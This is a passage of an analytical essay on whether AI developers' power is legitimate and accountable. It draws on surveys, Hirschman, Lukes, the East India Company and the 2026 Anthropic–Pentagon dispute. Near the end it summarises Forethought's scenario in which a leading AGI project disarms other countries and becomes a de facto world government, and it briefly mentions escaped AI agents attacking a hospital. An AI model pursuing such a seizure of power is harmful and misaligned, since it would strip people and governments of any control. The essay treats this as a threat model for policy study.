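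In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not its rivals followed. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside a company can see problems that a customer or a visiting inspector would miss. American bank regulators also station examiners in the largest banks, but those examiners have a legal right to see the books and can order a bank to change its practices. An evaluator who works at a company's invitation has these powers only if the company grants them.

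Later that month, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on what they called superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump would appoint someone to oversee it. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. An elected president took part, so the accord has a better claim to public authorisation than a company's own constitution. But he agreed its terms with the companies it is supposed to restrain, and Congress did not vote on it.

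| Arrangement | Who can change the rule? | Who can appeal? | Who can remove the decision-maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model constitutions | The developer | Users, but only to the developer | The developer's board |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic | Nobody | Anthropic's board |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, which sets the terms of access | Nobody outside the company | The developer can end the evaluators' access, and its board can dismiss executives |
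| White House accord | The president and the companies, any of which can withdraw | Nobody | Voters can remove the president, and boards can dismiss executives |

Some boards are less dependent on investors than Meta's. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose a majority of its directors, and OpenAI's non-profit parent appoints the board of its business. These arrangements could stop a company from putting profit before safety, but they do not make it answerable to the public, which chooses neither the trustees nor the non-profit's directors. The OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023 also shows that a board may be unable to use a power it formally holds.

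An outside body with the legal power to block a release would change the answers in the table. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would test models before release and might eventually have to approve them before they could be sold. He modelled it on FINRA, which the American securities industry funds to regulate stockbrokers. Stanger objects that FINRA has the same flaw as the Oversight Board. That comparison is too harsh, because a government agency must approve FINRA's rules, brokers can appeal to that agency, and most brokers cannot legally trade with the public without joining FINRA.

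### Whether companies need a mandate

The companies' defenders can reject the demand for authorisation altogether. A newspaper chooses which letters to print and a carmaker decides how fast its cars can go, and few people think either needs a public mandate. The law, customers and competition constrain them. On this view, an AI developer is in the same position. Courts can make it pay for the harm it causes, and legislatures can restrict what it sells. Users who dislike Claude's rules can choose ChatGPT, or run a model with fewer restrictions on their own computers. If legislators leave the companies free to write their own rules, that is also a democratic choice, and voters can replace the legislators.

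Defenders can add that a public constitution for AI could be more dangerous than several private ones. Whoever wrote it would decide what every model could say about politics, including about the government. China already reviews models before their release and requires them to respect "core socialist values". Abiri would reply that he wants rules written by the public, not merely by the state. But a government would have to organise the citizens' panels and enforce the result, and in a divided country the losing side may see the constitution as the work of its opponents. When several companies compete, people at least don't all have to live under one set of rules.

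This is a good argument for letting developers decide a model's tone, style and many of its refusals. It is less convincing when the people who bear the consequences are not customers. A job applicant rejected by an AI system did not choose the system and cannot switch to another. The same is true of a patient whose hospital is attacked by escaped AI agents. These people have only the law to protect them, and it may come too late or not exist yet. Most Americans in the Verasight survey wanted the federal government to be able to block a dangerous release, which suggests that they do not think the market is a sufficient check.

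Competition also protects customers only if they can leave. Stanger points out that people who have spent months teaching a chatbot about their work cannot take that context to a rival. Stanger wants companies to make it portable, like a phone number. Portability would strengthen the defenders' case, because a company whose customers can easily leave has more reason to listen to them. But if one developer pulled far ahead, it would help customers little, because no rival could offer anything comparable.

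## Tolerance without approval

People may keep quiet about AI developers' power without approving of it. Customers have some influence over a developer because they can switch to another chatbot, but many people who dislike the developers' power cannot escape it by switching. Others could act against it but think it would be pointless, or are waiting for someone else to act first.

### Leaving and complaining

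In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that gets worse. People can leave it, which he called exit, or complain to change it, which he called voice. A diner who gets a bad meal will probably try another restaurant, but a parent who dislikes the local school may complain first, because moving house is expensive.

Hirschman warned that exit can weaken voice. He concluded that competition from lorries was part of the reason Nigeria's state railway stayed so bad. The shippers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, had switched to lorries. The railway could manage without their money because the government covered its losses.

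Something similar could happen to AI developers. Annenberg's non-users were the most pessimistic about AI, but a company whose sales are growing will hardly notice that they never signed up. Without them, the customers it listens to are also more content.

Hirschman also pointed out that nobody can fully leave something that affects everyone. A family that pays for a private school still lives among people educated in public schools. Similarly, someone who deletes her chatbot account may still apply to employers who use AI to sort applications. According to Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives*, most Americans feel they have little or no say in whether AI affects them.

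For some workers, giving up AI can mean finding another job. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey in which 44% of employed adults used AI for work and 31% said their job required it. If everyone who is required to use AI does so, they make up about 70% of the people who use it at work. Their use reflects what their employers want and is very little evidence of what they think of the companies that make it.

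### When nobody wants to leave alone

Leaving is also harder when everyone else stays. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students who used TikTok or Instagram how much money they would want to deactivate their account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram.

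The researchers then described a larger study in which all participating students at the same university would leave together, and asked each student what this would be worth to them. Now the average student was willing to pay $24 for everyone to leave TikTok and $6 for everyone to leave Instagram. Students had a reason to be honest, because their answers could affect what happened to a student picked at random.

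Suppose we treat the larger study as a stand-in for a world without TikTok and set the value of that world at zero. The average student is then $24 worse off when she and everyone else use TikTok. If she alone quit, she would be another $55 worse off, or $79 in total. So she stays, although she would prefer that nobody had the app.

A general dislike of technology companies does not seem to explain the result, because students who answered the same questions about map apps wanted to keep them, even when giving them up meant that everyone else would lose them too. A bigger problem is that only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to join the study, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would rather live in a world without Instagram.

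This complicates the estimate that American users would want to be paid an average of $124.50 to give up AI for a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people about giving up AI while others kept it, the question that produced the $55. Part of the $124.50 may therefore be compensation for falling behind colleagues who still have AI.

There is some direct evidence that AI puts people in this position. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked 993 American parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child. Parents would pay about $11 more if 80% of the other teenagers in their state used AI than if only 20% did, an increase of more than 60%.

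The researchers also told roughly half of the parents, chosen at random, about an experiment in which students with access to AI later scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when they had to work without it. These parents became more pessimistic about AI's effect on children's skills, and 57% of them preferred that no student be allowed to use it, compared with 44% of the other parents. But they were willing to pay about as much for the subscription as the other parents were. The researchers asked parents why they let their own child use AI while preferring a ban, and the most common answer, from about a fifth of them, was that the child would otherwise fall behind.

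In a second experiment, the researchers did not mention AI's short-term benefits, and the warning reduced what parents would pay somewhat more, though the effect was still small. Parents expressed most of their worry by supporting a ban, so a company that looked only at its sales would have missed it.

The parents were judging AI in schools, not the power of the companies that make it. The trap also keeps people using AI in general more than it keeps them with any one developer. Unlike a student who leaves Instagram and loses touch with friends who are still there, a teenager who switches from ChatGPT to Claude can still keep up with the class.

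### Resignation

Those parents could imagine a ban that would help them, but other people put up with something because they think nothing will change it. Joseph Turow, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, calls this resignation, meaning that a person believes an undesirable outcome is inevitable and feels powerless to stop it.

*The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) found that most Americans did not consider discounts a fair return for their personal data, although marketers had claimed that this was why people handed it over. *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) reported a survey of 2,014 adults, supported by an unrestricted grant from Facebook. It counted people as resigned if they agreed both that they want control over what marketers can learn about them online and that they have come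 to believe they have little of it. In the survey, 91% agreed with the first statement, 79% with the second and 74% with both. The share agreeing with both had been 58% in 2015, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*.

This is a crude measure. Nearly everyone wants control, so nearly everyone who feels they lack it counts as resigned. Even if the two answers were unrelated, about 72% of people would agree with both (0.91 × 0.79). The 74% therefore shows mainly that people feel they have little control. It doesn't show that they have stopped trying, and only 46% agreed that trying to protect their data makes no difference.

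Turow and colleagues also asked people whether they would give their supermarket personal information in return for discounts, and 47% said yes. Of those who said yes, 81% were resigned, while only half believed in such trade-offs. These figures imply that about 51% of resigned people accepted the offer, compared with about 34% of everyone else. Resignation thus went together with accepting, but it was clearly not the only reason, since many people who weren't resigned accepted too.

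Resigned people were not especially ignorant. Among people with more than a bachelor's degree, 84% were resigned, compared with 70% of those with a high school education or less. This fits the view in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) that resignation is a rational response to surveillance and that companies' routine practices encourage it. Calling a document a "privacy policy" may be one such practice, since many people take the name as a promise to protect their privacy, although the document mostly explains how a company will use their data.

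Companies can benefit from this feeling even if they didn't intend to create it. In an interview published by the University of Sydney, Nora Draper said that feeling powerless over privacy can discourage people from acting, alone or together. AI developers may have the same effect when they tell people that AI is inevitable.

But people who have given up on protecting themselves may still want someone else to protect them. In the 2022 survey, 79% said it was urgent for Congress to regulate companies' use of personal information, and 53% said it was very urgent. Attitudes to AI look similar, since many Americans feel unable to avoid it and most want more regulation. People who are resigned keep using a product, but they have little reason to defend its maker when a politician proposes new rules.

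### Questions that never reach a vote

Resigned people know what they would prefer, but the political theorist Steven Lukes thought that power could also prevent people from forming such a preference. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he distinguished three dimensions of power. The first is the ability to win an open dispute, such as a vote in a city council. The second is the ability to keep a dispute from reaching the council. The third is the ability to influence what people want, so that they have no complaint to raise.

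Lukes drew on a study of air pollution by the political scientist Matthew Crenson. The neighbouring Indiana steel cities of East Chicago and Gary both had filthy air. East Chicago passed a law against it in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel alone dominated the economy, did not until 1962. Crenson found that the company had hardly needed to campaign against a law. Its reputation for power was enough to keep people from pressing the issue.

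The third dimension is harder to prove. An observer who claims that contented people have been misled needs some way to find out what they would otherwise want, because without it the same claim could be made about any satisfied customer.

John Gaventa, a political scientist who had studied with Lukes, looked for such evidence in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980). He studied the Clear Fork Valley, on the border between Kentucky and Tennessee. The American Association, a British-owned company, bought most of the land there in the late nineteenth century and later leased much of it for coal mining. Many residents remained very poor while the coal made other people rich, yet they seldom challenged the company.

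Gaventa found all three dimensions of power. The company and its allies had won earlier conflicts, some of them violent. Many families depended on the company for both their homes and their work, so they had good reason not to complain. He argued that after enough defeats, people stopped seeing a challenge as possible, and their silence made the next one even less likely.

Gaventa's best evidence comes from the early 1970s, when residents, helped by students and organisers from outside the valley, began to contest the low taxes on coal companies' land and set up their own organisations. He concluded that their earlier silence had not been consent. A sceptic could answer that the outsiders brought the grievances with them, or that ordinary fear of eviction explains the silence without any influence on what people wanted. The second objection is strong, but it does not undermine Gaventa's main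 conclusion, because people who are silent out of fear have not consented either.

No AI developer has this kind of hold over its users, because none of them is its users' landlord. Lukes's second dimension is easier to recognise. In the data-centre votes, for example, people could not choose who controls the models inside. Nobody need have planned this restriction, since towns can vote only on the building because local governments control land use but not AI models. In Ohio, the coalition that helped communities write their measures may have played much the same role as Gaventa's organisers, by giving people who already objected a way to act.

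### Opposition that stays hidden

People may also know what they want but pretend to want something else. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Someone who dislikes a government weighs the relief of speaking honestly against the risk of losing a job or a friend. If she stays silent, the opposition looks smaller than it is, and her neighbour, who faces the same choice, becomes more likely to stay silent too. A government can therefore seem popular long after most people have privately turned against it.

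Kuran developed the idea partly to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. He cites a poll taken in East Germany a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, which asked people whether they had expected such a peaceful revolution a year earlier. Only 5% said they had, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise, even though East Germans' own behaviour had brought the government down.

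The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) had shown how this can happen. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be acting before that person will join in. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 starts to protest alone. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one protester and joins. That makes two, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting.

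If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still protests, but nobody else is willing to join a single protester, so the protest ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, a difference no opinion poll could detect. Yet a reporter would describe the original crowd as furious and the second as calm except for one eccentric person.

The second crowd is also easy to set off. If one stranger joins the protest, there are two protesters, and the two people with a threshold of 2 join. That makes four, which is enough for the people with thresholds of 3 and 4. Soon everyone is protesting, although nobody in the original crowd has changed their mind.

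Granovetter's example is deliberately simple. Real people cannot see what everyone else is doing, and they care more about what their friends do than about how many people act in total. Still, the example shows why quiet is weak evidence of consent and why it can end suddenly, though it might also last for years.

Kuran's idea only partly fits American opinion about AI. Many Americans tell pollsters that they distrust AI companies, so there is no large hidden opposition of the East German kind. People who depend on the industry have more reason to hide their criticism. In 2024, former OpenAI employees revealed that the company had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing their shares. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. An office worker whose manager is enthusiastic about AI may also keep her doubts to herself. The pressure can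 work the other way too, since a novelist whose friends despise AI may not admit to using it.

Thresholds matter even where people speak freely. Someone can say openly that AI companies have too much power and still not cancel a subscription, join a union campaign or go to a council meeting until enough others do. Each of the data-centre votes showed people in other towns that they would not be acting alone.

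### How long a public reaction takes

Open opposition takes time to change the law. In one simulation of AI companies' growing power, public awareness lags behind visible job losses by about 1.5 years and policy lags behind awareness by another 2.5, so the companies have about four years to grow before policy responds.

Both numbers are the author's assumptions. The first reflects the idea that people are slow to see their own misfortune as part of a wider problem, and the author varies it between one and three years. The second is 2.5 years, though the laws the author cites for it took longer, four years for the European Union's data protection law and six for the American Sherman Antitrust Act.

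The author also assumes that companies can weaken a law after it passes, and reduces the law's strength by the share that lobbying cancels out. A law with a strength of 50 out of 100 would have an effect of 10 if lobbying cancelled out 80% of it. Under these assumptions, the chance to intervene closes around 2027. The author admits that the dates could be wrong by three to five years, which would put the deadline anywhere between 2022 and 2032.

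Opinion in 2026 moved faster than the first assumption suggests. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) describes a March Quinnipiac University poll in which 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in less than a year. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points between Annenberg's two surveys, taken a few months apart. The local votes came in November. Opinion shifted before any mass unemployment, but seven in ten respondents to the March poll already expected AI to cut jobs.

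How much this weakens the assumption depends on what the timing of the backlash is measured against. The backlash came before the large job losses that are supposed to trigger it, but more than three years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It may also have levelled off, since Quinnipiac's figure was 53% in September.

The second assumption has held up better. Voters restricted data centres within months, but through local land-use rules. The White House accord is national but only voluntary. A binding national law on the most capable models could easily take 2.5 years or more.

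A disaster could shorten both delays. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and fixed delays of 1.5 and 2.5 years can't account for a reaction that fast. But Congress passed the act with little debate, and it greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers. If the public tolerated AI developers for years and then suddenly demanded action after a disaster, it might get a law that moved the developers' power to the president without making anyone more accountable for it.

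## Where AI firms resemble states and where they do not

AI developers differ from early states in several ways, and each difference affects which of people's reasons for obeying a king could also lead them to accept a developer's power. One difference is that developers work under a government, so a president could take over their power, whereas the first kings had nobody above them.

| Feature | Early states | AI developers in 2026 | Account that carries over | Account that fails |
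|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Soldiers enforced the ruler's orders | No soldiers; developers rely on courts and police | Tilly on protectors who help to create the danger | Olson and Carneiro on rule that begins with armed men |
| Territory and leaving | Leaving could cost people their land or their lives | Customers can switch developers, but avoiding AI altogether is hard | Carneiro on people who submit to keep a good place | Carneiro on defeated villagers with nowhere to go |
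| Revenue | Taxes, which people had to pay | Prices, which people can refuse | Olson on why a ruler takes less than everything | Levi on paying because others pay |
| Public goods | Canals, defence and order | Mostly services for paying customers, with some benefits for everyone | Allen and colleagues on authority that meets a shared need, in part | Olson on why a ruler pays for a canal |
| Rivals | Rulers and bandits who fought over the same people | Developers who compete for the same customers | Tilly on rulers who need resources to beat their rivals | Hobbes and Olson on why one ruler is better than several |
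| Government above | None | National governments with armies, courts and taxes | Sánchez de la Sierra on armed groups where government is weak, in part | Theories of the first states, which had no superior |

### Force, prices and rivals

Olson's warlord and Carneiro's victorious villagers both gained power by force. A developer has to go to court even to collect a debt or stop someone from copying its model. People therefore did not come under developers' power in the way these two theories describe.

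Carneiro's account of the Amazon fits better, because people there submitted to a chief although they could have left. A graphic designer can likewise refuse to use AI, but she may earn less if the clients who pay best expect her to use it.

A company without rivals sets its price as Olson's ruler sets a tax, to collect as much money as possible. Suppose 100 people value a chatbot at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100 a month, and serving them costs nothing. The company earns most by charging $50, just as the ruler earned most from a 50% tax. Half of the people buy, paying $2,500 in total and getting $1,250 more in value than they pay. The other half are no worse off than before the chatbot existed, whereas the ruler's subjects were much worse off than if nobody had taxed them. Customers therefore have a better reason than subjects to tolerate the arrangement, though this example leaves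 out people whom the company harms without selling them anything.

Another difference is that competition helps customers but harms villagers. If a rival forces the price down to $20, 80 people buy and their gain rises to $3,200. But two bandits who rob the same village will each take more than a single bandit would, because whatever one leaves, the other may steal, so villagers want only one. Hobbes' and Olson's arguments for a single ruler therefore give customers no reason to want a single developer, although fear of dangerous models might.

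In Levi's theory, taxpayers are willing to pay if their neighbours pay too, but an AI subscriber doesn't care whether her neighbour subscribes unless she is afraid of falling behind. The theory fits AI developers better than their subscribers, because a company that spends heavily on safety wants to know that its rivals are doing the same and that someone will punish cheats. The White House accord offers developers a promise but no punishment for breaking it.

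Olson's ruler built canals because he could tax the extra harvest. The closest equivalent that AI developers provide is the repair of software that everyone depends on. *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), a Chinese-language news report from unwire.hk, says that some of the organisations in Anthropic's restricted trial of its Mythos model found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the organisations fixed. A hospital patient may be safer as a result without ever having paid Anthropic. Unlike the ruler, Anthropic cannot tax the patient, so it has to hope for goodwill or for sales to the people who do the repairs.

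The most important difference is that AI firms have a government above them, because that government can change the other differences. It can break up a monopoly, forbid a practice or seize a data centre. The armed groups in eastern Congo were also nominally under a government, but they flourished where it could not reach. The American government can easily reach OpenAI's offices. A closer precedent for AI developers is therefore a company that held state powers but still answered, at least on paper, to its home government.

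### How a company came to rule Bengal

Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. By the late seventeenth century the Company governed Madras, Bombay and the island of St Helena, where it ran courts, raised taxes and kept garrisons. It claimed the right to do so under both English royal charters and grants from Asian rulers, and appealed to whichever suited it. The historian Philip Stern's *The Company-State* (2011) disputed the long-held view among historians that the Company was a business that turned into a government in the 1750s, almost by accident.

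The political scientists Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman compared the English East India Company with other company-states in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020). European rulers wanted to profit from distant trade but could not afford to conquer or govern the places it came from, so they let companies raise the money, negotiate and fight on their behalf. In Asia these companies mostly survived by deferring to far stronger local rulers. The English Company lost a war with the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb in the 1680s and had to pay a fine and beg his pardon before it could trade again.

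The Mughal empire weakened after Aurangzeb's death. In 1757 Robert Clive secretly won over a commander serving the nawab who governed Bengal, then defeated the nawab at Plassey with a small Company army. In 1764 the Company beat a larger alliance that included the emperor, Shah Alam II. The following year, the emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. He was in no position to refuse, but the grant was still useful to the Company because it could now collect taxes as an officer of the emperor.

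A farmer in Bengal may have noticed little change when the East India Company first took control. The nawab kept his title and his criminal courts. Muhammad Reza Khan, an experienced Mughal official, managed Bengal's revenue for the Company until 1772, and landholders called zamindars continued to collect it from the villages. The Company minted coins in the name of the Mughal emperor Shah Alam until 1835, 29 years after his death.

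Soldiers, most of them Indian, backed the East India Company's tax collectors in Bengal. These sepoys served for wages, which the Company tended to pay more reliably than its Indian rivals did. Bengal's taxes covered the wages, so the people of Bengal funded the army that made it dangerous for them to refuse the tax. La Boétie had described tyranny in much the same way.

Nobody surveyed the farmers, so it is hard to say how many thought the East India Company's rule was rightful. Some bankers and zamindars profited from it. Peasants in Rangpur district rebelled in 1783 against extortion by a man who collected revenue for the Company. Most people probably paid whoever had the emperor's grant and the soldiers, as they had done before.

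According to Olson's theory, a ruler who expects to stay should be careful not to ruin his subjects. But the East India Company kept up its tax collection through the famine of 1769–70, which may have killed millions of people in Bengal. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that it had collected more in 1771 than in 1768. Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the Company's officials wanted to make their fortunes and go home, and wouldn't care if an earthquake swallowed the whole country after they left. Although the Company itself stayed, they behaved more like Olson's "roving bandits", who take what they can and move on. An AI developer's executives and investors might also have a shorter time horizon than their company if they can sell their shares within a few years.

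### How Parliament took the power back

The British government had a stake in Bengal's revenue too, because the Company agreed in 1767 to pay it £400,000 a year. By 1772 the Company was close to bankruptcy and needed a loan, which gave ministers the chance to regulate it. The Regulating Act of 1773 set up a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta. From 1784, a Board of Control led by ministers could overrule the directors on political questions. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and all its remaining commerce in 1833, so for its last 25 years in power the Company governed without trading.

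Phillips and Sharman argue that company-states declined partly because ideas changed. Europeans came to think that ruling was for governments and trading was for companies, and a body that did both began to look improper. Governments had also become more capable of doing work they once had to delegate.

In May 1857, sepoys mutinied at Meerut and marched to Delhi, where they asked the elderly Mughal emperor, Bahadur Shah II, to lead them. He had no army and lived on a pension from the East India Company, but the rebels still thought his name would rally people after a century of Company rule. The British suppressed the rebellion and, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman 2026), concluded that so much economic and military power should not be in private hands. The Government of India Act 1858 gave the Company's territories, armies and administration to the Crown, under a Secretary of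 State who answered to Parliament.

The people of India could not vote for the British Parliament, so the change made their rulers accountable to Parliament but not to them. People outside the United States who use American AI models would be in a similar position if Congress took control of the developers. Congress might also act slowly. Parliament passed its first major law on the Company's government of India eight years after the grant of 1765, and took 93 years to end that government.

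Chesterman thinks governments could conceivably nationalise AI companies if their systems became essential to security or the economy and regulation failed. He sees no appetite for this at present. By his account, only China has successfully broken up large technology companies, in a campaign from 2020 to 2023 that reduced their share value by trillions of dollars.

### What AI developers borrow from governments

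The East India Company got its authority from both the English crown and the Mughal emperor. Parliament, which was stronger than the Company, eventually took back the powers the crown had granted. The emperor was too weak to do the same and ended up living on a pension from the Company. Whoever grants power to a company therefore needs to stay strong enough to take it back.

AI developers rely on governments to protect their property through law, but no government has given them the right to tax or rule anyone. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) list other forms of government support, including subsidies, research grants, protection from antitrust cases, and priority access to chips and electricity. A government can withhold most of these, and Singh and Reuel suggest that even a threat to cut a developer off from the power grid could restrain it.

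AI firms can also gain public trust through their dealings with governments. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it reached an agreement worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense. A bank considering whether to buy Claude may well find this reassuring.

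Trust in an AI developer is a judgement about a supplier. The East India Company could show a landholder the Mughal emperor's grant, whereas Anthropic has no document from any public authority that entitles it to decide what people may ask a machine. Developers can get that kind of authority only from their contracts with users, which do not cover people who never signed one.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

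In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

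Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and his colleagues on February 24, 2026. He told them that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it, and gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for companies whose products could expose the government to spying or sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Hegseth was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier.

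Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and accused the company of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

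On August 27, the California court ruled that most of this was illegal. The judge found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them and had given it no chance to answer beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon could still buy AI from other companies.

A federal appeals court in Washington then upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one on September 25. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the California court applied a law that requires a bad motive, while the Washington majority applied a different law and found no such requirement in it. The dissenting judge thought both laws required a bad motive.

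The majority saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But it thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would redesign Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November the government opposed the request, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree.

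Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon began changing suppliers rather than accept them. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration that was still unfinished in September, more than six months after the president's order. The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so it remains unclear whether it could have forced Anthropic to provide an unrestricted model.

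Other officials kept dealing with the company. The California court noted that the government was discussing with Anthropic the use of Mythos in sensitive work. In December, unwire.hk reported that cybersecurity teams in the American public sector could now use a newer version through a government cloud service. Teams must first pass Anthropic's verification programme, so a company the Pentagon calls a security risk is deciding which public bodies it can trust with its model.

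Hegseth may have cared less about the limits themselves than about who would decide when they applied. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could apparently accept those terms. But this explanation is only a guess, because OpenAI's summary does not make clear who decides under its contracts.

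The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the outsiders who filed arguments on Anthropic's side in Washington, among them 149 former judges, a group of retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Tilly defines legitimacy by the backing of other authorities, and by that definition Anthropic had some legitimacy in this dispute, although most of its backers no longer held office. The judge in California helped it most, by striking down the executive branch's wider boycott.

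Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" about how AI could concentrate power. A citizen could take it as a warning about either side. She might object that an unelected company was setting terms for the army, or that the army wanted a powerful tool for surveillance without promising not to use it on her. If the second worries her more, she has a reason to tolerate a developer's power, and that reason has little to do with the developer's products. The developer may be able to refuse the government something that she cannot.

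### If one developer pulled far ahead

Hegseth could do without Anthropic because he had other suppliers. In January 2026, the research organisation Forethought published *AGI and World Government*, a short note it describes as work in progress. It considers whether, if there were no comparable alternative, the first project to build artificial general intelligence might become the government of the world without anyone planning it.

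The argument begins with the rules that the project gives its AI. By default, the project's governing board would write them, interpret them when they are unclear and change them when they fail. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, the project might soon be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other country without bloodshed. Everyone else would then have only as much power as the project chose to give back. Forethought calls these abilities speculative. They depend on AI progress that is fast, continues for a long time and needs little outside help.

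Forethought thinks a private company is less likely to reach this position than a project run by one government or several. The company's own government starts with far more force, can watch what the company is doing, and can take control when it sees the danger. The Pentagon's conduct in 2026 supports part of this. Its officials threatened to compel a company over two contract clauses, so they would surely not ignore a company that was about to outgrow the state.

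The history of Bengal is less reassuring. Aurangzeb also started with far more force than the East India Company, which had to beg his pardon in 1690, but by 1765 a later Mughal emperor could not refuse its demands. The empire had been weakening for decades, for reasons mostly unrelated to the Company, and the US government today is not in that condition. But the comparison shows that a government's initial advantage protects it only if the government acts before losing it. If AI progress were as fast as the scenario requires, the government might have months to notice, decide and survive a challenge in court, which is less time than it needed to replace Claude.

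The other weakness Forethought identifies is company boards, which nobody has designed or tested for governing political power. If the AI obeyed the chief executive, the result would probably be a dictatorship. If it obeyed the board, the chief executive might outwit the directors, make a deal with them or start ignoring them. Even if the board kept control, power would lie with the largest shareholders, who are a small part of society. Under Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's non-profit parent, different people would hold that power, but they would still be a small group.

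For these reasons, Forethought would prefer the first such project to belong to a coalition of democracies. Members would have fixed shares of the vote and renegotiate the arrangement after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty, because otherwise they might try to stop the project by stealing the model or bombing the data centres. Forethought thus proposes to win outsiders' acceptance through exchange, but it would be hard for a project that could disarm everyone to make its promises credible.

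The paper claims that the possibility of a world government makes these features more attractive, not that they are best overall. It also assumes that governments have much more legitimacy than companies to exercise political power. The polls support this assumption on safety rules, which most Americans want the government to set, but they have not covered a government project that could rule the world.

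### When the company and the government join

Forethought expects a government to step in and take over. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes another possibility, in which the government and AI firms become partners. He presents this as an unlikely disaster worth planning for.

In Carvalho's scenario, politicians want faster growth and fear foreign rivals, so they exempt AI companies from many ordinary laws. The exemptions help these companies buy others, until they also own much of the energy and transport industries. By then they are too important to security for the government to leave them alone, and they become public-private partnerships inside the security services. Such a partnership could pressure a whole country by cutting off its AI, as a general strike cuts off its labour. Carvalho notes that the concentration would depend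 on how hard it was for competitors to catch up with the leading models.

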